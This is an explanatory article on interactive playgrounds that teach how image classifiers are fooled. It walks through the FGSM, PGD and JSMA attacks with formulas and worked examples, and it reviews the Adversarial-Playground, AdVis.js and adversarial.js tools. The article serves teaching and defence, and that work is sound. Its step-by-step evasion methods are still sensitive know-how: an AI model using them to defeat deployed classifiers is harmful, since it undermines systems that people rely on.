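# Adversarial-Example Playgrounds: Interactive Tools That Teach How Classifiers Can Be Fooled

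## What a playground does and how the attacks behind it work

An adversarial-example playground is a program, usually a web page, in which a learner alters an input and watches a classifier's prediction change. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a message, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to make the model give a wrong prediction. Playgrounds exist mostly for teaching. They let students and developers cause these errors themselves, on a model that does well on ordinary inputs.

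*ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND* (Norton and Qi, 2017) describes one of the earliest of these tools. In a typical session, the learner picks a handwritten 6 from a set of sample digits. The image appears above a bar chart of the probability the model assigns to each digit from 0 to 9, and the bar for 6 is the tallest. The learner then chooses an attack, sets its strength with a slider, selects 5 as the target class, and presses a button. A second image appears next to the first, with its own bar chart. Some pixels have visibly changed, but a person still reads the image as a 6. If the attack has worked, the tallest bar is now the one for 5. The learner can then lower the slider to find out how little change is enough to fool the model.

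### From pixels to probabilities

Each sample digit is a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, so the model receives 784 numbers. From these it computes ten scores, the logits, one per class. A final function, softmax, converts the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The results are all positive and add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest result. With two classes, a single score s is enough, and the probability of the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of +2 gives 0.88.

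The height of a bar is the model's confidence in that class. Under attack, that confidence can be far higher than the chance that the model is right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Training a classifier requires a measure of its error, called the loss and written as J in the formulas below. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13, and a probability of 0.13 gives a loss of about 2. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient is a list of the rates at which the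 loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly.

An attack uses the same calculus but holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, which has one entry per pixel. A positive entry means that brightening that pixel increases the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes all 784 entries in one backward pass through the network, which makes some attacks fast enough for a live demonstration.

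### What counts as an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and made changes that a viewer could hardly notice. AlexNet then labelled all the altered photographs they showed "ostrich". NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classes adversarial examples under "evasion attacks" and traces them to earlier work, including 2004 research on linear spam filters. It also credits Biggio and colleagues with discovering, independently and in the same year as Szegedy's group, that an attacker can use gradients to find adversarial examples.

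An adversarial example must cause a mistake. Many people assume that it must also be invisible to the eye, or that the term covers any case in which a model and a human disagree. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reject both definitions because either would rule out an adversarial example that works on people. In their experiments, perturbations built to fool ten image models also swayed the answers of people who saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds.

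That requirement is hard to apply to pictures, because an altered photograph no longer shows a real scene and so has no independently correct label. Elsayed and colleagues adopt the convention that the correct label is the one people gave the original image. A playground that counts the second prediction as wrong relies on the same convention, which holds only while the change is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half of the full range can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier could then do better than guess. If a playground's slider allows changes that large, a wrong prediction at that setting is not evidence of a weakness in the model.

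### Targets, norms and budgets

In a targeted attack, the attacker names one wrong class t and looks for the closest input that the classifier f assigns to it. Norton and Qi write the problem in this form:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) = t

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The untargeted problem is easier, because every solution of the targeted problem also solves it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that one could run a targeted attack against each wrong class and keep the closest result. Some targets are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest class, the hardest class and a random one. In a playground, a learner who fails to turn a 6 into a 1 at a given strength may still be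 able to turn it into a 5.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation, the change added to the original. Three norms are in common use, and which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm used. The table compares two ways of altering a 784-pixel image whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel moves by 0.05 | One pixel goes from black to white |
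| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Number of pixels that change | 784 | 1 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 1.4 | 1 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any single pixel | 0.05 | 1 |

The single white dot is the smaller change by L0 and L2, but by L∞ it is twenty times as large as the other. Carlini and Wagner say that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one. The choice of norm affects what a learner sees, since attacks that limit L∞ spread a faint texture over the whole picture, while attacks that limit L0 change a few pixels, often by a lot.

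The two formulas above ask for the smallest change that works. Most live demonstrations turn the question round. They fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the attack may make, and look for the change within that budget that raises the loss most:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In this formula, θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and δ for the perturbation. The strength slider in such a demonstration sets ε, which is hard to interpret without knowing the pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues use ε = 0.3 for handwritten digits, with pixels from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 for small colour photographs, with pixels from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second value is about 0.03, a tenth of the first.

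### The Fast Gradient Sign Method

Szegedy and colleagues approximated the targeted problem with a general-purpose optimiser, which they had to run repeatedly to find the right balance between a small change and a wrong label. This was slow. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the Fast Gradient Sign Method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The program runs the image through the network, then computes the loss for the correct label and the gradient of that loss with respect to each pixel. It keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. The program brightens each pixel by ε if its sign is positive and darkens it by ε if its sign is negative. Playgrounds that display the result also have to keep every pixel value between black and white.

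The attack can discard the sizes of the gradient entries because the L∞ budget limits each pixel's change separately. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. Changing an unimportant pixel less doesn't let the attack change another pixel more, so the attack maximizes this sum by moving every pixel as far as the budget allows, in whichever direction increases the loss.

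In the targeted version of the attack that Carlini and Wagner describe, the sign in front of ε flips and the target t replaces the correct label: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)). The step now lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner also stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible perturbation. If FGSM fails to change a prediction at some slider setting, a better attack with the same budget might still succeed.

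### A worked example

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear model with two classes, A and B. The model multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by a weight and adds the products to get the score s. In this example, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and an image of class A has a score of +2, which gives A a probability of 0.88.

Brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, which lowers the loss. FGSM therefore darkens all the pixels with positive weights and brightens all those with negative weights. With ε = 0.05, changing one pixel lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but changing all 784 lowers it by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. The score drops from +2 to −1.92 and the probability of A from 0.88 to 0.13, so the model now assigns a probability of 0.87 to the wrong class.

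If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.05, the perturbation is exactly as large as the first by all three norms, but its effects on the score mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, so a typical result leaves the probability of A between 0.87 and 0.89. To change the prediction, the sum would have to fall more than 14 standard deviations from its average, which will not happen in practice. The next table shows the results a learner would see while moving the slider.

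| ε | Score after FGSM | Probability of A | Standard deviation of the shift from random ±ε noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | −0.35 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0.04 | −1.14 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | −1.92 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The prediction flips at ε ≈ 0.026. Many tiny changes add up when they all push the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score moves by εmn. Random noise moves it only in proportion to the square root of n, so the gap widens as images get larger. On a 10 × 10 pixel image with the same weights and budget, FGSM would shift the score by only 0.5, and the prediction would not change. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change per input that exactly negates a linear model's score as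 twice the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For this example, that is 4 / 78.4, or about 0.051.

In practice, though, a black pixel cannot get darker and a white pixel cannot get brighter, which the arithmetic above leaves out. If the image contained only pure black and pure white pixels, placed without regard to the weights, about half of the changes would have no effect and the shift would shrink to about 1.96. The image would then land almost exactly on the boundary between the classes, and the learner would need a slightly larger ε.

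Real digits behave much like the example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model of this type to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a linear model, the same pattern of changes works on every image of a class, and here the pattern looked nothing like a 3 or a 7. Szegedy and colleagues' experiments also showed that random noise is a weak attack. A classifier still got 51% of digits right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

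Goodfellow and colleagues thought this adding-up was the main reason deep networks fail too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that explanation with measurements on real networks.

### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known picture in the field also comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. GoogLeNet, an image classifier with a thousand classes, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, which made no visible difference to the photograph, it answered "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports both figures. The attack pushes the image away from "panda" without targeting "gibbon" or any other class.

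An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. Elsayed and colleagues note that the panda's perturbation is smaller than the step between levels, so a standard PNG file cannot hold it. According to *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), a perturbation of this kind often changes no pixels on a monitor. A playground that repeats the panda demonstration has to pass the exact numbers to the classifier, because saving and reloading the altered picture may distort or erase the attack.

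Slightly rotating or rescaling such an image is also usually enough to restore the original label, according to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Elsayed and colleagues are slightly more positive, crediting the panda attack with a "moderate but limited" ability to survive geometric changes. A learner who prints the panda and holds it up to a webcam will probably not fool the classifier.

### Projected Gradient Descent

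In the linear model the signs of the gradient stay the same however far the image moves. In a deep network they change along the way, and one long step may follow directions that were right only at the start. Projected Gradient Descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. In the version that Mądry and colleagues use, it works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and +ε.
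2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: wherever a pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, set it to the nearest value that the budget allows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Steps 2 and 3 can be written as xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y))), where Π is the projection. Mądry and colleagues take 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 for digits, and 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8 for colour photographs. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so a pixel can move from its original value to the limit with steps left over.

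They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together. From this they conjecture that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better, though they say they cannot rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

Developers can use the same gradients to defend a model. In adversarial training, they attack the model while it is still learning and train it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Models trained this way resist attacks better, though NIST warns that they usually lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

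Researchers usually judge such a model by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The next table gives the figures that Mądry and colleagues report for two adversarially trained models.

| Attack on the model | Digits, ε = 0.3 | Colour photographs, ε = 8 of 255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (digits) or 7 steps (photographs) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
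| PGD, 100 steps with 20 restarts (digits) or 20 steps (photographs) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

For comparison, a digit model without adversarial training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone, so the defence clearly has some effect. But the photograph model scores 56% under FGSM and 46% under PGD with the same budget, so a playground that offers only FGSM will make a defended model look more robust than it is. There is still a good practical reason to offer only FGSM, because it needs one gradient computation, while 40 steps of PGD need 40.

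### What the attacker can read

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. Attacks that rely on this access are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. NIST describes grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights.

Black-box attackers can still find adversarial examples. If the model returns probabilities, they can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the probabilities change. If it returns only a label, they can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

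An attacker can also make examples that fool a substitute model and hope that they fool the real one. Szegedy and colleagues found that they often do, though unevenly. Examples made for one linear digit model caused a 48.1% error rate on a small neural network, while random noise about twice as strong caused 5%. For other pairs of models, the error rate was as low as 2%.

The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is easy to get wrong in a playground. A learner who presses the FGSM button sees only pictures and bars, but the attack is white-box because the program uses the model's gradient. It is a black-box attack, done by hand, when the learner rewords a message or holds a prop up to a camera and uses the predictions to decide what to try next.

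### How playgrounds differ

Playgrounds differ most in what they let the learner change. In Norton and Qi's tool, the learner chooses the image, the attack, its strength and sometimes the target, and the algorithm generates the adversarial image. Other tools let the learner change the input directly, by swapping words in a text or putting on a hat in front of a camera. Pixel budgets are of little use for such changes, since the L∞ norm doesn't meaningfully measure how much a hat changes an image.

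Where the attack runs affects speed and access. Norton and Qi ran it on a server with a graphics processor because they judged that a browser-only version would be too slow for networks of the necessary size. That design requires someone to keep a server running. Later tools compute the attack in the learner's browser.

Designers disagree most about what to display. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) criticises the plain comparison of two images, which explains little when the images look identical. It also warns that changes to handwritten digits are so visible that learners may become overconfident about spotting attacks. The tool it presents, AdvEx, adds a view of how an attack affects a whole dataset. The earlier tool Bluff highlights the neurons and connections that an attack exploits. *Panda or not Panda?* objects that this makes Bluff hard to extend to models with a different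 architecture. That is a real drawback, but showing only inputs and outputs leaves out what happens inside the network.

Much of this depends on the intended user. Norton and Qi hoped the same page would serve both non-experts and security specialists. You et al. design for people who have some background in machine learning but are new to adversarial attacks, and they consider experts' visual tools too complex for this group. A tool for schoolchildren has to explain attacks without using the word "gradient".

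## Adversarial-Playground (2017): attacks on handwritten digits, computed on a server

Norton and Qi modelled Adversarial-Playground on TensorFlow Playground, a Google web page. The tool began as Norton's capstone research project. According to the project's code repository, QData's *Adversarial DNN Playground* (2017), the aim was to do for evasion attacks what Google's page does for neural networks in general.

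### TensorFlow Playground as a model

*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, where visitors build a small neural network and watch it train. The network takes two numbers as input, so every possible input is a point in a square. Visitors pick one of four artificial data sets, such as two intertwined spirals of dots, choose the number of layers and units, and press play. A heat map colours each point of the square by the network's current output and updates during training. Each unit inside the network has its own small heat map, so visitors can see how later layers combine straight dividing lines into curved regions.

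Smilkov and colleagues wanted all changes to be "rapid, incremental and reversible", and they gave the page the tagline "You can't break it. We promise." The page's web address updates with the current settings, so a teacher can send a class a link to a particular network. The page does all its computation in the visitor's browser, using a small library the designers wrote instead of TensorFlow.

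The page became popular. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, calls it a "go-to tool" for building intuition, and *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) still uses it as a model. There is less evidence about what people learn from it. Smilkov and colleagues mention onlookers who laughed and gasped as a network failed on the spirals, and Reddit users who competed to solve them, but they don't report testing what anyone learned.

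Norton and Qi kept TensorFlow Playground's web page format and simple controls, but to teach attacks they had the learner change the input to a fixed network instead of the network itself. A digit consists of 784 numbers instead of two, so a flat heat map can't show the model's answer for every possible image. The learner sees two points in that space, the original and the altered digit, and has to imagine the boundary between them. Results also appear more slowly, because the learner has to press a button and wait.

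### Choosing an attack and a digit

The learner first chooses an attack from a bar at the top of the page. The tool offers FGSM, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), and a faster version of JSMA that Norton and Qi developed for it. FGSM is untargeted here, so the learner picks a target class only for the two versions of JSMA.

The parameter that the strength slider sets also depends on the attack. For FGSM it is ε, and for JSMA it is Υ (upsilon), the share of pixels that may change. So a learner can't tell which attack is stronger by setting both sliders to the middle.

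The repository supplies eleven sample digits, one for each class and a second 9 that the model misclassifies before any attack. The extra 9 usefully shows learners that the model also makes mistakes without an attacker. Hovering over a pixel shows its exact value, so a learner can check whether the attack changed it slightly or turned it fully white.

### Why the server attacks and the browser draws

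Norton and Qi ran the attack on a server for speed, because it targets a convolutional network (a standard design for image classifiers) that is larger and deeper than anything a visitor builds in TensorFlow Playground. The server code is in Python, so other developers can also add any model or attack written for TensorFlow.

In the first prototype, the server also drew the pictures. It wrote an image file of around 20 kilobytes to disk and sent it to the browser. Norton and Qi measured an average wait of 4,821 milliseconds. They then had the server send only the 784 pixel values and the ten probabilities, and let the browser draw the pictures. The average wait fell by about 31%, to 3,335 milliseconds. Faster downloads accounted for only 350 of the 1,486 milliseconds removed, and the rest came from work the server no longer had to do. The averages rest on just 10 to 16 requests, but the difference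 is large enough to take seriously.

More than three seconds is still a long time to wait after moving a slider. Norton and Qi considered two collections of colour photographs, CIFAR and ImageNet, but chose the handwritten digits of MNIST because attacks on small images run faster.

### The saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues designed JSMA to keep the number of altered pixels small, so it uses the L0 norm (*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, 2015).

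JSMA needs more information than FGSM does. Instead of the gradient of the loss, it uses the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each class's score changes as each pixel gets brighter, which for digits has 784 × 10 entries. To turn a 6 into a 5, the program takes these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. For every pair of pixels, add up two rates. The first, α, is the rate at which the score for 5 rises when both pixels get brighter. The second, β, is the combined rate for the other nine classes.
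3. Discard every pair unless α is positive and β is negative. From the remaining pairs, choose the one with the largest value of −α × β.
4. Turn both pixels fully white and take them out of the search.
5. Repeat until the model answers 5, the number of changed pixels reaches the limit Υ, or no pixels remain.

For a pair of pixels p and q and a target class t, the two sums are:

α = ∂Fₜ/∂xₚ + ∂Fₜ/∂x_q

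β = Σ (∂Fⱼ/∂xₚ + ∂Fⱼ/∂x_q), over all classes j other than t

Papernot and colleagues search for pairs because few single pixels pass both tests. In their example, one pixel has a rate of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes. It fails alone because brightening it would also raise the other scores slightly. A second pixel, with rates of −0.5 and −6, fails because brightening it would lower the target's score. The pair passes easily, with summed rates of α = 4.5 and β = −5.9.

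The scores F are the ten values before softmax. Papernot and colleagues found that softmax makes the rates of change too extreme to be a good guide. Softmax would also make the other classes lose whatever probability the target gained, so β would equal −α for every pair and one of the tests would be redundant.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on 30,000 digits, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong digits while changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.1% succeeded. A successful attack changed 32 pixels on average, which took about 16 rounds of the steps above. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets, and 0, 8 and 9 were the easiest.

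### A problem with the signs

Papernot and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that darkens pixels instead of brightening them. For this version, the program reverses the tests in step 3 and looks for a negative α and a positive β, because if brightening a pair of pixels would lower the target's score, darkening it will raise that score.

Norton and Qi print these reversed signs in their algorithm. In a longer version of the paper, they also print them for the original JSMA, which they credit to Papernot's group. That group's own pseudocode is for brightening pixels and has the opposite signs. CleverHans, the open-source attack library where Norton and Qi got their standard JSMA, also requires a positive α and a negative β when it brightens pixels.

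Norton and Qi say that the program modifies the two pixels, but not whether it brightens or darkens them. Their pseudocode is correct if the attack darkens pixels and wrong if it brightens them. Combining the printed test with step 4 above would push the image away from the target class. The running program succeeded too often to have made that mistake, but its success rates don't show which direction it used. At a similar limit, they fall between the 97.1% that Papernot and colleagues achieved by brightening and the 64.7% they achieved by darkening.

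The direction affects what a learner sees. Most of a digit image is black background, which can't get any darker, so a darkening attack has to erase parts of the pen stroke, while a brightening attack can add white specks around it. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced a variant that doesn't require the attacker to choose a direction or a target in advance.

### Searching fewer pairs

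The 784 pixels of a digit form 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs, and in every round JSMA examines all the pairs still available. Norton and Qi's version, the Fast Jacobian Saliency Map Apriori (FJSMA), shortens this search. It ranks the pixels by their effect on the target's score, then considers only pairs with at least one pixel in the top k. The idea comes from Apriori, a data-mining algorithm that saves time by ruling out unpromising combinations early.

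With k at 15% of the pixels, the top group has about 118 pixels, and the program examines roughly 118 × 783 = 92,000 pairs. That is 30% of the original number, or slightly less if pairs that come up twice are counted once. The shortcut can miss the best pair when neither pixel ranks high for the target, for example when both work mainly by lowering the other classes' scores.

Norton and Qi compared FJSMA with the CleverHans version of JSMA on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. In the next table, the evasion rate is the share of digits that the attack converted successfully, and the last column is the ratio of the two times. The FJSMA figures are for k = 15%.

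| Limit on changed pixels (Υ) | JSMA evasion rate | FJSMA evasion rate | JSMA time | FJSMA time | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.658 | 0.613 | 0.606 s | 0.414 s | 1.46 |
| 15% | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.745 s | 0.473 s | 1.58 |
| 20% | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.807 s | 0.483 s | 1.67 |
| 25% | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.803 s | 0.484 s | 1.66 |

The loss in evasion rate is small, at least at limits of 15% and above. Norton and Qi's abstract says that FJSMA ran twice as fast as JSMA, but in their measurements it was only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and no other value of k they tried gave a larger speed-up.

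The shorter search also probably does not explain all of the gain in speed. Raising k from 10% to 30% triples the number of pairs, yet at the 15% limit the time barely changed (0.468 and 0.464 seconds). Norton and Qi conjecture that the search no longer dominates the running time on such small images. But they were also comparing their own code with somebody else's. At k = 20% and above, their approximation usually had a higher evasion rate than the full search, which they attribute to implementation details. Those details may also account for some of the gain in speed.

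At the 15% limit, FJSMA saves 0.27 seconds per image. If that saving carries over to the live tool, it shortens the learner's 3.3-second wait by about 8%, far less than Norton and Qi gained by moving the drawing to the browser.

The evasion rates are not a reliable measure of how strong JSMA is in general. A GitHub commenter who ran the CleverHans attack against a different network reported 95% success when changing at most 10% of the pixels, compared with 65.8% in Norton and Qi's table. Although the comment is informal and the networks differ, a failed attack in the playground is weak evidence that a digit is hard to attack.

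The shortcut wouldn't have been enough for photographs. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has about 1.3 billion pairs, and setting k to 15% would still leave hundreds of millions. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, report that JSMA runs out of memory on ImageNet. Their replacement drops the pair search and takes 2.9% of JSMA's time on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. But it is untargeted, so a playground that adopted it would lose the menu of target classes.

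### What learners might take away

Norton and Qi report tests of only speed and evasion rates. They say the tool helps non-experts understand why an adversarial example can fool a classifier, but they didn't test this on any users. They argue for its teaching value by pointing to TensorFlow Playground's success in classrooms, but that page shows much more of how its network works.

The learner sees that a 6 has become a 5, with little indication of why. JSMA could partly explain the change, because it calculates a saliency map of the pixels that count most towards the target, but the interface that Norton and Qi describe does not display this map. When Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on a completely black image, it produced recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. Seeing that result would give a learner some idea of which shapes the model classifies as a 5.

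The objection from You and colleagues is that such visible changes could give learners a "false sense of security". They are right that the changes are visible. At a limit of 15%, JSMA can alter up to 117 pixels, each from black to white if it brightens the background, and this is obvious when the two images are side by side.

Papernot and colleagues showed 349 people online unaltered and altered images, and asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. People correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of those with changes to fewer than 14.29% of the pixels. When more pixels were changed, the figure fell to 71%. So people can still read a moderately altered digit, which is all that an adversarial example requires. The experiment doesn't establish Papernot and colleagues' claim that people could not perceive the changes, because nobody asked the participants whether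 the images looked tampered with.

Visible changes are also useful for teaching. The learner can confirm that the image still looks like a 6, see where the attack changed it, and compare the setting at which the model fails with the setting at which the digit becomes hard to read.

We don't know whether learners do become overconfident. You and colleagues say that the digits *could* have this effect but offer no measurements. A simple experiment would have one group use a digit playground, then ask that group and a control group to sort attacked photographs from clean ones and say how sure they are. Until somebody does this, the objection is a good reason to follow the digits with at least one attacked photograph, where the change is invisible, but a weaker reason to stop using digits as a first example.

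### Extensions that Norton and Qi proposed

Norton and Qi wanted to add photographs from CIFAR and ImageNet so that learners could compare how one attack behaves on different kinds of image. They also suggested letting learners choose among models, including some with adversarial training. With a single model, a learner can't tell whether a result comes from the attack or from a quirk of that network.

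They also proposed adding stronger attacks, such as those of Carlini and Wagner, but these take much longer to run. In the longer version of the paper, they suggest computing the results in advance for a selection of slider settings. This looks more practical than they make it sound. Eleven sample digits, nine targets and 20 slider settings make 1,980 images per attack, or about 1.6 megabytes at one byte per pixel. A browser could load them all at once and respond to the slider immediately, without a server to compute anything. Learners couldn't try new digits, but the standard interface doesn't allow that anyway.

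## AdVis.js and adversarial.js: attacks computed in the user's own browser

Norton and Qi ran their attacks on a server because browsers were too slow. A year later, speed was mostly no longer a problem. In March 2018, Google released TensorFlow.js, a library for running neural networks in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Two later playgrounds use it. AdVis.js (2018) lets learners attack their own photographs with a slider, and adversarial.js (2020) lets them choose which wrong answer the model should give.

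### What TensorFlow.js changed

Plain JavaScript is slow at the arithmetic that neural networks need, and browsers don't give web pages direct access to the graphics processor. *TensorFlow.js* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2019) describes a way around this using WebGL, a standard that lets web pages draw 3D graphics. A graphics processor computes the colours of many pixels at once, so the library stores the numbers in a network layer as if they were pixels, and the processor computes them in parallel.

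They timed MobileNet, a small classifier for photographs, on one 224 × 224 pixel image. On a 2014 laptop, plain JavaScript took 3,426 milliseconds and WebGL took 49. The plain JavaScript time is close to the 3.3 seconds that a learner waits in Adversarial-Playground, so Norton and Qi had good reason to doubt the browser's speed in 2017.

TensorFlow.js can train models as well as run them, so it already has the gradient functions that an attack needs. For FGSM, the program can compute the gradient once per photograph, because the pattern of signs depends on the image and the label but not on ε. When the learner moves the slider, the program only has to rescale the pattern, add it to the photograph and classify the result. At 49 milliseconds per classification, it could update the prediction about 20 times a second.

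Teachers also benefit because students don't have to install anything. The makers of ML5, a library for artists and students, identified installation as the first barrier for beginners. A page with no server-side computation costs little to keep online. Photographs can stay on the learner's device, which matters when they show classmates. Visitors can also read the code. In TechTalks' *Create adversarial examples with this interactive JavaScript tool*, Kenny Song, who wrote adversarial.js, gives this as a reason for using a static page.

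The browser has to download the model's weights, so it can compute a white-box attack without a server. Any company that puts a classifier in a web page therefore gives its visitors all they need to attack it in the same way.

These attacks run less reliably on phones than on laptops. Smilkov and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the library could run on 99% of desktop computers but only 52% of Android devices. Some phones also compute with 16-bit numbers, which round very small values to zero. This can stop an attack, because a confident model often has tiny gradients, and FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged where its gradient is zero. The adversarial.js page carries a warning that the demo won't work properly on phones without 32-bit support.

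### AdVis.js: a slider for the learner's own photographs

*AdVis* (Lin and Soylu, 2018) describes a tool from a computer vision course at Georgia Tech. The learner uploads a photograph, and the page shows the model's class scores and a heat map of the regions that contributed to a prediction. A slider sets ε for an FGSM attack, and the altered image, scores and heat map update as it moves. Lin writes in *Real-time adversarial attacks with Tensorflow.js* (2018) that, as far as he and Soylu know, they were the first to generate adversarial examples in a browser in real time.

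AdVis.js therefore shows learners an attack on a photograph, which a digit playground does not. The attack also feels more personal because learners know what is in the picture and can see that it still looks the same.

The model is the first version of MobileNet, which Howard, Zhu and colleagues designed for phones (*MobileNets*, 2017). Even without an attack, it classifies only 70.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. It also gives every photograph one of a thousand labels, even if none of them fits. A learner who sees a strange label can check the prediction at ε = 0 to find out whether the model was already wrong before the attack.

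With the slider, unlike a "Generate" button, the learner can watch the score of the original class fall well before the label changes, then move back and forth across the point where it flips. That point is specific to this attack and this photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the slider moves it along a single straight line through the space of all such images. A stronger attack may find a much closer point where the label changes. The label could even change back further along the line, because FGSM computes its direction from the gradient at the starting point.

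### How the heat map works

The heat map is a class activation map, a technique from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It relies on how some networks compute their final scores. MobileNet's last convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 7 × 7 numbers. A number is high where the network has found a certain visual pattern. The network averages each grid into one number F, then multiplies these averages by weights specific to the class:

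S = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄F₁₀₂₄

Averaging and weighting can happen in either order. If a program applies the weights first, separately in each cell of the grid, it gets a map that shows where the score comes from:

M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀₂₄f₁₀₂₄(x, y)

Here f₁(x, y) is the value of the first feature map in the cell at (x, y). The average of M over all cells equals the class score S, apart from any constant the network adds at the end. The program enlarges M to the size of the photograph and overlays it as colours.

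The next table shows a worked example for an invented network with two feature maps, a 2 × 2 grid and two classes. Suppose map 1 responds to fur and map 2 to wheels.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature map 1 (fur) | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Feature map 2 (wheels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| "Dog": 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 |
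| "Car": −0.25 × map 1 + 0.5 × map 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The scores are 1 for "dog" and 0.25 for "car", which softmax turns into a 68% probability of "dog". The heat map for "dog" is bright at the top left, where the fur is.

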